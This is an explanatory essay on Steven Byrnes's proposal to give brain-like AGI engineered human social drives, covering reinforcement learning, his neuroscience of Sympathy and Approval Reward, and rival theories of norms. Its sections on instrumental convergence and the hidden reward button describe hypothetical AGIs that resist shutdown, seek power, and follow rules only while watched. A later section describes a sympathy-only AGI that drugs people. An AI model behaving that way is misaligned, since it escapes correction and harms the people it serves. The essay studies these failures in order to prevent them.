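# Human social instincts as a model for the motives of brain-like AGI

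## What is brain-like AGI, and where would its motives come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do all the thinking and planning that people can, including in fields it hasn't been prepared for. Brain-like AGI would get this general ability from the same kinds of learning algorithm as the human brain. Nobody has built one. The most detailed work on how to make one safe is by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. He first published a series of essays on the subject in early 2022, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes his latest revision of them.

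Such a machine would have a component that determines, directly or indirectly, everything it comes to want. Byrnes says no one knows what code programmers should write there to avoid an AGI that is indifferent to whether people live or die. Humans are one place to look for ideas, since most grow up caring about at least some other people and about what those people think of them. He proposes to work out which inborn drives produce that concern, and then to give a machine engineered versions of them.

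### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods by which a program, usually called an agent, learns from trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Programmers write the reward function, which is the rule that computes this number. For chess, it could return 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent learns by becoming more likely to repeat actions that are followed by more reward, and less likely to repeat those followed by less. The same learning algorithm can become a strong player of chess or Go, depending on the reward and data that the programmers supply.

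Chess also shows the main difficulty: the reward comes at the end, long after the moves that earned it. Actor-critic designs deal with this by adding a second learner. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates the value V(s) of each situation s, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, usually with distant rewards counting for less. After every step the algorithm computes an error,

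δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

in which r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If δ is positive, the step went better than the critic had estimated, and the algorithm raises V(s) and makes the actor's last action more likely. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the winning positions to the moves that led there.

A model-based agent also learns a model of its world, so it can work out the result of an action before taking it. A planner proposes a course of action, the model predicts where it would lead, and the critic scores the prediction. The agent keeps a plan that scores well and replaces one that scores badly.

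Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he classifies brain-like AGI as actor-critic model-based RL, "broadly construed". He needs the qualification because reward in the textbook version depends on the agent's situation and action, while in his account of the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking. Much of his hope for social drives depends on this difference.

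### Innate drives and learned desires

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. He says the parts that do, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum and make up more than 90% of the brain. The subsystem's outputs are useless early in life and become useful as experience adjusts its billions or trillions of parameters. It contains the world model, the planner and the critic.

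The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its logic comes from the genes. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which documents each state requires, because both contain many specific rules that each meet a practical need. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another makes mice flee when a dark shape expands overhead, as a diving bird would. The Steering Subsystem also sends reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Squirrels and people may have similar learning algorithms in the cortex. On this account, squirrels bury nuts and people chase status largely because different rewards train them, though Byrnes admits that the example is oversimplified.

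Hunger shows how the two parts work together. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds when the body is short of nourishment. These neurons produce the sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. An innate drive like this is a reward signal that the genes fix. Suppose a hungry child eats bread from a bakery on the corner. The reward teaches the critic to give a high score to thoughts of going to the bakery. Years later, the same person leaves work early to get there before it closes. This desire to reach the bakery is learned. The genes could not have specified it, because no neuron stood for that bakery until the child learned about it.

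The Steering Subsystem also has no direct access to ideas such as debt or popularity, so any account of social drives has to explain how a fixed circuit could respond to a learned concept like "my friend is disappointed in me".

An essay in *Asterisk* that is sympathetic to Byrnes calls his theory "far from validated in its details", but also cites several lines of independent evidence. For instance, Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company, and in songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the tutor's song. For the division itself, the essay cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the division, because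 a region full of special-purpose circuits would need more cell types than a large general learner. However, a count of cell types doesn't show what any of those cells reward.

According to Byrnes, most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think evolution built specialised modules into it. If they are right, some of the mechanisms behind human social behaviour may be in the cortex, and engineers who copied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss them.

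### Language models and reward-driven agents

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, gets its abilities differently. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of mostly human writing. It can then continue a text roughly as a person would have.

Developers then tune the language model on human ratings. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use many such choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score R. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))), so equal scores mean even odds and a large gap means the rater will almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring answer. RL then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, typically with a penalty for drifting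 too far from what it produced before.

Language models are also trained with a reward function, but only after imitation has given them most of their abilities. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes writes that language models behave somewhat like people who care what others think of them, which he finds unsurprising given how much imitation of people has shaped them. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to become AGI.

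A brain-like AGI would have no such starting point. It could read everything people have written and predict human behaviour very well, but its world model would store all of this as knowledge about people. How it used that knowledge would depend on its reward function.

Several prominent researchers expect AGI to come from agents of roughly this type. Byrnes names the RL researchers David Silver and Rich Sutton and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. The Astera Institute is the organisation whose plans come closest to his scenario. Since its founding in 2020, it has run an AGI program, Obelisk, on the hypothesis that natural intelligence could reveal computational principles that current AI lacks. In February 2026, its co-founder Jed McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George, a researcher from Google DeepMind, would lead the AGI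 work alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. McCaleb put the commitment at over $1 billion in the coming decade.

Two other groups borrow from the brain with narrower aims and do not present their work as a route to AGI. The Allen Institute's *Developing AI models that learn like a real brain* (2026) describes how Denis Turcu, a fellow at the institute, uses a detailed brain map to change how machines learn. The University of Maryland leads a project that turns findings about astrocytes, brain cells that do not signal electrically as neurons do, into algorithms.

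Many AI researchers expect language models to reach AGI first. According to the Asterisk essay, they think a large enough model may need neither continual learning nor an explicit world model. If they are right, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. People who expect AGI to be brain-like still concede that language models have strengths. McCaleb says that scaling up the present architecture has produced remarkable results and will probably continue to. Byrnes describes enthusiasts who ask what could be left once models excel at Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. He also grants that a coding assistant told to fix memory leaks will usually fix them rather than just delete the code.

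He doubts that current systems can carry out long projects without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. McCaleb likewise says that current systems lack long-range planning and continual learning, among other things. These judgements are about the systems of early 2026, and such lists quickly go out of date. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might take more or less time.

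### Why social motives would be missing

Byrnes argues that to get a working AGI at all, developers will probably have to build in curiosity, and perhaps a drive to attend to human speech, at least early in training. To make it useful, they will add a reward for whatever they want done. *Two subsystems* gives the example of a drive to increase a bank balance, which no animal has ever had but a programmer could write in an afternoon. Sympathy, guilt and loyalty serve neither purpose, and nobody knows how to code them, so developers who take the easiest path will leave them out.

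An algorithm that learns and plans will not develop these motives on its own. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. It would not, as Byrnes puts it, "start fighting for justice". This part of the argument seems solid for agents that learn from scratch.

He has less evidence for his claim that general intelligence doesn't require social instincts. His main case is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They can explain what honour or justice requires without being moved by it, and they can carry out elaborate plans. But he grants that they have some social instincts, since manipulating people interests them more than manipulating toys. These cases show that intelligence is compatible with a very unusual set of social drives, but no human case can show whether it could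 develop with none at all.

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, also divides the brain in two, but he argues that a machine modelled on the neocortex would be as harmless as a map, because a neocortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes agrees that it has none, but replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. He argues that an AGI that does anything will also have a reward function, and that the danger depends on what the programmers put in it.

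### How an agent without them would plan

A consequentialist desire is a desire about how the future turns out, such as wanting a world without cancer, as opposed to wanting to be honest in this conversation. Agents with consequentialist desires have reasons to plan ahead and remove obstacles, and many of these reasons are the same whatever the goal. Agents with very different long-term goals therefore tend to seek the same means, such as power and self-preservation. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. For example, an AGI that wanted to cure cancer would have reason to acquire money and computers, prevent anyone from switching it off, and make sure it kept wanting the cure until it had one.

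The bank-balance drive would work well at first and fail later, once the AGI was competent enough to think of borrowing the money or hacking the bank. RL researchers routinely see smaller versions of this failure. When an agent misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes expects this process to keep working until an AGI can foresee being switched off. From then on, the AGI would treat a programmer's correction as an obstacle to plan around, and the easiest way to avoid it may be to behave well while it is being watched.

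Byrnes argues that most reward functions give no protection here because they are behaviorist, meaning that they depend only on outward actions and events and ignore what the agent is thinking. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, he expects the robot to end up wanting her to notice it following the rules, which is compatible with breaking them when she isn't looking. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* he says that almost every reward function in the literature is of this kind, including those for language models. He also extends the argument to future language models, provided their competence comes overwhelmingly from RL and no longer from imitation, a change that could blur the line between them and brain-like AGI.

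None of this makes a ruthless AGI inevitable. Byrnes rejects the view that powerful agents must have only consequentialist desires. He also rejects the hope of building AGI without any such desires, since it would get little done and a less cautious competitor would overtake it. People have both consequentialist and non-consequentialist desires, and human societies have still developed science and a world economy.

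### The two paths of 2022

The 2022 series describes two broad ways to give an AGI better motives. On the controlled path, designers decide what the AGI should try to do, such as carrying out its supervisor's wishes or designing a solar cell without dangerous side effects. They then shape its motivation towards that target using the reward function, inspection of its internal workings and other tools. On the social-instinct path, designers reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human kindness and conscience, remove what they do not want, and install the rest, without specifying such a target. Their confidence in the result would come from understanding the process that produced the AGI's goals.

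Byrnes recommended work on both, partly because designers could combine them. By the 2026 *Notes*, he had become much more pessimistic about the controlled path and was focusing on social drives. He warned engineers not to copy the human drives slavishly, because an AGI would not grow up in a human body at human speed, and because human traits such as bloodlust and teenage angst would be undesirable in an AGI. He would start with two reward signals that respond to other people's feelings, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

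## How might a brain turn other people's feelings into reward?

Suppose Ana notices that her boss, Ruth, is angry with her, and immediately feels bad. The reaction is innate, but Ana had to learn who Ruth is, what a boss is and what that tone of voice means. As with the bakery, her genes could not specify which neurons in the cortex would represent "Ruth is angry with me", yet those neurons have to trigger the reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

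The layout of the cortex helps only a little. Some regions specialise in sound and others in sight, so an innate circuit could identify a pattern as related to recent sounds. But hearing that Ruth is angry should produce a very different reaction from hearing that a stranger is angry, even though both involve the same kinds of data.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024; third version released as a preprint in May 2026) hypothesizes that the Steering Subsystem doesn't need access to the cortex's concepts. Under this hypothesis, it only has to detect when Ana's attention is on a person and, at that moment, pick up a feeling, which is a kind of signal it can already use.

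### Noticing a person

The brainstem runs its own simple checks on sensory data. In vision, these pick up crude patterns of shape and movement, so a check that evolved for spiders will also respond to centipedes. Byrnes argues that nearly all animals have such detectors for their own species, since nearly all of them treat their own species in ways they treat nothing else, such as when they mate, fight or care for young. In people, the detectors would respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Any of these detectors would switch on a signal that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of the same species. For humans, we can call it the "person flag".

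Ana also reacts to Ruth when Ruth is out of the room. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, which are small learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each predictor takes in activity from the cortex, estimates whether a particular innate reaction is about to occur, and then corrects itself using the difference between the actual and predicted reactions. After a few encounters with spiders, a predictor will fire at the word "spider" or at the thought of a dark corner in the basement, and its output alone can set off the jittery reaction. In the same way, a predictor can learn to switch on the person flag when Ana merely thinks about Ruth.

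In Byrnes's theory, this is how thoughts can produce reward, which they can't do under a behaviorist reward function. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains why a brain would work this way. If it punished only the sight of a spider, a person could close her eyes and feel fine, and she would soon learn not to mind spiders she can't see. A predictor prevents this by also triggering punishment when she believes a spider is nearby. Similarly, if Ana realises an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment, the reward comes then, although nothing outside her head has changed.

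### Reading a feeling

Predictors have to learn from the right moments. Suppose Ana is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs across the floor. If her brain associated the fright with whatever she was thinking about, she would become afraid of concerts. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by forcing her attention onto the spider and by letting the visual predictor learn only while she is attending to what is in front of her.

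He thinks the brain uses the same tools to identify feelings. Through interoception, it constantly senses the state of its own body, including heart rate, temperature and pain. The cortex learns to model these sensations and so develops a pattern for being stressed. A predictor then learns that when this pattern is active, Ana's body is actually stressed. It learns this only while she is attending to her own body. The unlabelled pattern in the cortex now produces a signal that the Steering Subsystem can use.

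Now Ruth walks in, looking tense:

1. Ana's brainstem detects a face, turns her eyes and attention to Ruth, and switches on the person flag.
2. For a fraction of a second, the flag reduces her attention to her own body. The cortex's model of feelings no longer has to match what her body is doing.
3. The model settles into whatever best fits the rest of her cortex, which is busy modelling Ruth. Ruth looks tense, so the "stressed" pattern becomes active.
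4. The predictor that learned from Ana's own stress responds to the pattern. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem handles this output as information about Ruth.

Learning has to be off at this moment. Otherwise the predictor would be corrected each time Ruth's stress did not show up in Ana's body, and it would gradually stop responding to Ruth's stress.

Ana may also find meeting Ruth stressful in itself. Byrnes attributes this stress to a separate predictor that learns from what Ana sees, so her brain can register her own dread and Ruth's mood at the same time.

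He calls the event a "transient empathetic simulation", but admits that even this may be an overstatement. The event requires only that Ana's concept of Ruth, as Ruth looks right now, activates her concept of stress. Ana doesn't have to take Ruth's perspective or share her stress. Innate social reactions that work this way can respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what she sees or thinks. If Ana works out that Ruth is looking at a saxophone, Ana's Steering Subsystem can't respond to this directly, because it has signals for pain and goosebumps but none for saxophones.

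### From feeling to reward

Byrnes calls the next stage the "compassion / spite circuit". When the person flag is on and a predictor signals pleasure or displeasure, the circuit treats the other person as pleased or displeased. Two settings determine how rewarding the other person's pleasure or displeasure is.

If Ana's friend-or-enemy setting for Ruth is "friend", Ruth's pleasure is rewarding to Ana and her displeasure is punishing; if it is "enemy", the effects are reversed. Byrnes has not worked out how the brain arrives at this setting. He suggests that it moves towards "friend" when good things come from Ruth, such as food when Ana is hungry, and he expects many other influences.

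The size of the reward depends on how much Ana's physiological arousal (her body's state of alertness) briefly jumps when she notices someone. Byrnes thinks this jump tracks how much is at stake for her. She may feel equally warm towards her neighbour and her boss, but she will react more strongly to her boss's mood.

Byrnes argues that the circuit that makes Ana want Ruth to be happy also makes her want Ruth to be happy with *her*. Ana's person detectors respond strongly to eye contact, a face turning towards her and someone saying "hey", and at each of these moments the other person is thinking about her. Her strongest rewards from Ruth's feelings therefore tend to come when those feelings are about her, so she learns to want Ruth's approval.

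Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want my friend to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friend to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with my enemy |

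These names describe different kinds of situation in which the same circuit fires. Approval Reward matters most for the rest of his theory, since he traces much of human norm-following and status-seeking to it. He thinks other drives, including play, loneliness and a drive to be feared, have their own circuits.

Byrnes grants that compassion and the desire for approval seem to vary fairly independently, although if one circuit produces both, the most compassionate people might be expected to crave approval the most. He explains this by proposing that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but does react to eye contact will get most of her social rewards while others are attending to her, so she will end up caring more about approval. He suggests the opposite for many autistic people, who may react readily to people nearby but find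 eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He bases these explanations on everyday impressions and his reading about autism, and he has not tested them.

He has also changed his mind about whose approval people want. He used to think that the more Ana admired Ruth, the more she would want Ruth's approval. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake when they interact. One of his examples is his nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

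### A worked example

Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram and gives no equation. A simplified one, with invented numbers, shows how the settings combine:

reward = s × a × f

Here s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a is arousal from 0 to 1, and f is the feeling the other person seems to have, from −1 for misery to 1 for delight.

Suppose a hungry office worker could eat a colleague's lunch. Eating it would bring a reward of 0.3, and the colleague would be upset, with f = −0.5. If the two rewards simply add up, the totals are:

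| Colleague and worker | s | a | f | Social reward | Total, with lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, ordinary arousal | +1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Enemy, ordinary arousal | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Friend, very low arousal | +1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.025 | +0.275 |

A worker with ordinary arousal leaves a friend's lunch alone and enjoys taking an enemy's. A worker with very low arousal eats her friend's lunch even though she knows exactly how upset he will be.

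The last row corresponds to Byrnes's account of sociopathy. He proposes that its root cause is low arousal, which weakens every reward from the compassion / spite circuit but leaves hunger and most other drives at their normal strength. This would explain why some people understand others' feelings well but are not moved by them.

Cruelty is harder to explain this way. Low arousal shrinks spite as much as sympathy, so the formula predicts indifference. Byrnes attributes the dominance-seeking of some sociopaths to the separate drive to be feared. But in his 2024 sketch, arousal scales that drive too, so he would have to assume the drive is exceptionally strong in these people to begin with. He has also suggested that some sociopaths are cruel because it relieves boredom.

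Research on psychopathy, the more common term in the scientific literature, could also count against him. In *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, Marsh (2013) discusses how the condition affects the way people experience and recognize fear, and asks what this implies about whether emotions are distinct states or vary along dimensions such as arousal. If the main problem is specific to fear, general low arousal would be the wrong explanation.

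The formula also leaves out some of what Byrnes believes about the circuit. He expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do, so switching from one to the other could change the kind of behaviour as well as its intensity. He also thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant even when nothing bad is happening.

### What the neuroscience supports

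Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of the theory. He regards the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as rock-solid, and feels "pretty good" about the use of attention and the brief simulation. He describes the compassion / spite circuit as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

| Part of the theory | Where Byrnes places it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Innate visual detectors | Superior colliculus, in the brainstem | Published research, though a neighbouring area may do some of the work |
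| Short-term predictors | Amygdala, lateral septum, part of the nucleus accumbens | Published research on learning in the amygdala; he has not pinned down the cells |
| Brief jumps in arousal | Locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in humans | Published recordings of activity rising and falling within half a second |
| Control of attention and learning rate | Signals from the brainstem, perhaps using acetylcholine | Research supports the general idea; the pathways are guesses |
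| Predictor that reads other people's feelings | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex | Guess |
| Person flag | Medial preoptic hypothalamus | Guess |
| Friend and enemy neurons | Medial hypothalamus | Conjecture; to his knowledge, nobody has found them |

The theory's better-supported parts do many jobs in the brain, most of which have nothing to do with other people. Nobody has located the parts that would make it a theory of social instincts.

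Animal experiments are consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them, as the friend setting would predict. However, he points out that rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without simulating its feelings. He also found no evidence that rats make flexible plans to harm rats they hate, so rats may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

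To look for the person flag, he would start with a known detector, such as one for faces, trace where its neurons send their signals, and study each target in turn. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would help, and he thinks one is feasible within years.

Byrnes expects much less from psychological experiments. A reader of *Social drives 1* put several awkward cases to him. One was envy of a friend who wins an award, which Byrnes called a form of frustrated craving and not a social instinct. Another was compassion for an injured enemy. Byrnes answered that someone who feels like an enemy can feel like a friend a second or two later, when one attends to something else about him. A third was guilt about something nobody will ever discover, and Byrnes answered that a person can be sure of not being found out and still have a gut feeling that she might be. The reader then suggested recording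 the activity of people's facial muscles to see whether admiration and condemnation ever occur together. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result of almost any experiment of this kind, partly because nobody knows what a participant is thinking about.

Each of these answers is plausible, but if a theory can explain either result, neither result supports it. Byrnes acknowledges the risk of making up explanations after the fact. Until someone finds the neurons or shows that they don't exist, the main argument for the circuit is that it explains a lot with few parts.

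### Rival explanations

Other researchers start from norms and ask why people follow them. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews list several kinds of existing theory, including ones based on reinforcement learning, on the brain's attempts to reduce its prediction errors, and on mechanisms that evolved specifically for norms.

*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, published in Emotion Researcher, describes a theory of this last kind. It holds that people have a "norm system", a set of mechanisms for learning the rules around them, following those rules and punishing people who break them. In Byrnes's theory, people innately find approval rewarding and learn what earns it, with no separate norm system. If the norm system exists, an AGI given only Approval Reward would lack much of what makes humans follow rules.

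Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the claim that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution. Byrnes can accept that there is no innate machinery for rules, since his circuit responds to feelings. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to his view. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that this helped transmit norms. This requires people to find approval rewarding, and Byrnes's circuit is one possible reason they do.

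But people might also learn to find approval rewarding. A baby whose parents smile while they feed it could come to value smiles without any special circuit. In Byrnes's general view of learning, however, a learned desire fades once it stops predicting innate reward. If so, learning alone would not easily explain why adults still enjoy praise that brings them nothing else.

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, argue that people often conform without seeking approval. They describe people feeling obligated to do what others expect, for example to suppress a cough in a quiet hallway or put off a trip to the toilet during a lecture. They accept that people also care about their reputations, but treat this as a separate motive.

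Their explanation begins with energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and signalling between neurons accounts for much of this. On their account, the brain saves energy by predicting its input and passing on only the errors, so surprises are costly. Suppose Ruth expects Ana at nine and Ana arrives at eleven. Ruth is surprised, revises her picture of Ana and begins to act differently, perhaps by checking up on her. Ana now finds Ruth harder to predict. In their model,

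Ana's prediction error from Ruth ∝ |b − p|,

where b is what Ana does, p is what Ruth expects her to do, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Ana can keep her own costs down by keeping b close to p. As she learns this, she starts to feel uneasy before she violates an expectation, even if nobody would punish her for it. Theriault and colleagues think that nearly everyone develops this sense of should from general abilities such as memory and associative learning, so they see no need for an innate circuit.

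It is unclear whether the energy savings are large enough to motivate anyone. Theriault and colleagues say that the exact relation between prediction error and energy use is unknown, and that mental tasks do not drastically raise the brain's energy use. They also accept that it can be pleasant to surprise people, as with jokes, so the model holds only when other things are equal.

The two theories should lead to different predictions when Ana deals with someone she dislikes. Approval Reward requires her to see the other person as a friend, so an enemy's expectations should have little influence on her. The sense-of-should theory has no such condition, because an enemy who is surprised also becomes harder to predict. An experimenter would have to study such pairs in private, since in public Ana might be conforming because of onlookers.

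If Theriault and colleagues are right, people follow norms partly because they need others to stay predictable, and copying Approval Reward would not reproduce this motive. Engineers might try to build it into an AGI as well, but it could weaken as the AGI became more capable. Theriault and colleagues note that Ana may sometimes be able to foresee how Ruth will react to a surprise, in which case surprising her is less of a problem for Ana. An AGI that could predict people's reactions far better than Ana can would have less reason to do what they expect.

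## What good could a drive for approval do in an AGI?

Byrnes wants an AGI to have Approval Reward mainly because he thinks Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own. An AGI with Sympathy Reward and no other social drive would come to want people to have more pleasure and less displeasure. Because this is a consequentialist desire, the AGI would have reasons to gain power, and anyone who preferred a difficult life to a pleasant one would be an obstacle.

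In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines such an AGI strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. He concedes there are worse futures, but thinks the vast majority of people wouldn't want this one.

People have a weak version of the same motive. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes writes that sympathy gives us some motivation to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend in a machine that simulates a wonderful life. Most of us wouldn't do either against the friend's wishes. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which he thinks opposes that motivation and usually outweighs it.

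Sympathy Reward also tempts people to look away. If a friend's suffering makes Ana feel bad, she can relieve the feeling by helping or by thinking about something else, which is often easier. Byrnes thinks people keep paying attention partly because they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would lack that reason to keep paying attention.

### Credit, blame and norms

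If Ana helps Ruth finish a report and Ruth is pleased with her, Ana immediately gets Approval Reward. She learns to look for ways to help people she likes and admires, to make sure they know about it, and to avoid blame. Byrnes says that we call these motives a desire to help when they work well. They can also work badly, leading people to hide problems, compete for credit and flatter each other.

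Some writers explain all this as a pursuit of status, in which Ana helps Ruth so that Ruth will admire her later. Byrnes thinks Ana finds Ruth's pleasure rewarding in itself, but he calls the dispute minor because both theories predict nearly the same human behaviour. The difference could matter more in an AGI, because wanting future admiration is a consequentialist desire, and a powerful enough agent could satisfy it by altering people's brains.

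Approval Reward also leads people to pick up norms, mostly from those whose opinion they care about. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately break, the norms of 40-year-olds. The drive doesn't determine what the norms are, so people will try to be honest or ruthless depending on which their friends admire.

Byrnes explains norm enforcement in the same way. If Ruth admires honesty, Ana can show that she shares this value by being honest herself or by criticising a colleague who lies.

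### Approval from people who aren't there

These motives also work when a person is alone. Byrnes's explanation of why is the most important step in his argument, since the motives would be of limited use if they worked only in company. Ana's predictors respond even to the thought of Ruth, so she gets a small reward when she imagines Ruth being impressed. This is much weaker than the reward for impressing Ruth in person, but it is immediate and takes almost no effort.

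He suspects that most people do this constantly, often without noticing. He wouldn't be surprised if they did it 10,000 times a day, though this is a guess. His evidence is mostly introspection. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he eventually realised he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

He thinks this reward is what we sometimes call pride. Suppose Ana finds a wallet on an empty street. If she imagines what Ruth would think of her, returning it feels good and keeping it feels bad, even though Ruth will never find out what she did.

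Byrnes also uses imagined approval to explain self-image. When Ana thinks about herself, she tends to picture herself as others would see her, so the thought feels good if they would admire what she is doing. Suppose she likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire readers, she will think of reading as something she truly wants and of her walks as restlessness. If they admire people who spend time outdoors, she will regret being "addicted" to her book. Imagined approval therefore affects which desires she wants to have, what she uses willpower for, and what she would change about herself if she could.

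Pride could be useful for AGI safety because it doesn't have to be about the future. Byrnes points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. People who care in this way don't try to brainwash the character into liking them. Likewise, an AGI that took pride in being honest right now would have less reason to seize power than one that wanted to maximise the admiration it receives.

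He gives his own honesty as an example. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught, even if the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. Yet he is hardly bothered by publicly disagreeing with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that his main motive is pride in being honest and correct, rather than fear of punishment.

The traits an AGI took pride in would still matter, and Byrnes describes two ways a person can come to take pride in a trait. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes calls the first pathway "person-first" and the second "desire-first".

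He worries that the person-first pathway would teach an AGI to come across well, whether or not it is being honest, because that is what wins a supervisor's approval. He has more hope for the desire-first pathway. An AGI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to take pride in being clear and honest with people. However, he is still unsure how this pathway works in humans, so it is far from a design.

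### The hidden reward button

Engineers might hope to get the same result with ordinary RL, for example with the secret button for rewarding rule-following. If each press gives the robot a reward of 1, the possible cases are:

| What the robot does | What the engineer believes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | It followed the rule | 1 |
| Follows the rule | Nothing, because she isn't watching | 0 |
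| Breaks the rule | It broke the rule | 0 |
| Breaks the rule | Nothing, because she isn't watching | 0 |
| Breaks the rule | It followed the rule | 1 |

The reward depends on what she believes. Even if the robot initially valued following the rule for its own sake, it would lose that desire. Each time it followed the rule unseen, it would get less reward than its critic predicted, so the error δ would be negative and the critic would lower its estimate of the value of following the rule unseen. Being seen to follow the rule would keep its high value. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says that this desire to be noticed following rules would have a "sociopathic, deceptive, ruthless undercurrent".

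The button has to be secret for this example to work. If the robot could see the engineer pressing it, it would probably come to want the button pressed, and would eventually try to take the button from her.

Approval Reward differs because it responds to what the agent is thinking. When Ana considers keeping the wallet, she may think of herself as someone who keeps other people's money, and that thought triggers a punishment before she acts. Ana's reward function has access to signals about what she is thinking, which Ruth doesn't have. A robot with a similar reward function could get a punishment for planning to break a rule, even when nobody else is in the room.

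This removes one route to deception, but Byrnes concedes that his pessimistic argument also applies to at least some reward functions that respond to thoughts. The agent might learn to think about something else, or to imagine a more indulgent audience. One reader of his essay reported doing the latter. The reader, self-described as having been "pathologically selfless", deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval they wanted with a fictional character of their choosing. They began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them any more.

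One anonymous self-report is weak evidence about people in general, but it describes the kind of failure that would matter most in an AGI that could edit its own mind. Another reader raised that possibility, and Byrnes answered that he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

### Can approval hold sympathy back?

Even if an AGI did feel something like pride, it might not feel enough of it. Suppose that the AGI expects 0.8 of Sympathy Reward from drugging an unhappy person, while the thought of doing so costs it 0.5 of Approval Reward. If k is the strength of Sympathy Reward relative to Approval Reward, and the two simply add up, then

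total = 0.8k − 0.5.

With k = 0.5 the total is −0.1 and the AGI leaves the person alone, but with k = 1 it is +0.3 and the AGI drugs them. These invented numbers illustrate an argument in *Notes*. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward makes the AGI maximise bliss and an extremely weak one has no effect, so Byrnes infers that somewhere in between, it should make the AGI care about people without overwhelming everything else. He doesn't know where that range is, and the argument doesn't show that it is wide enough for engineers to hit.

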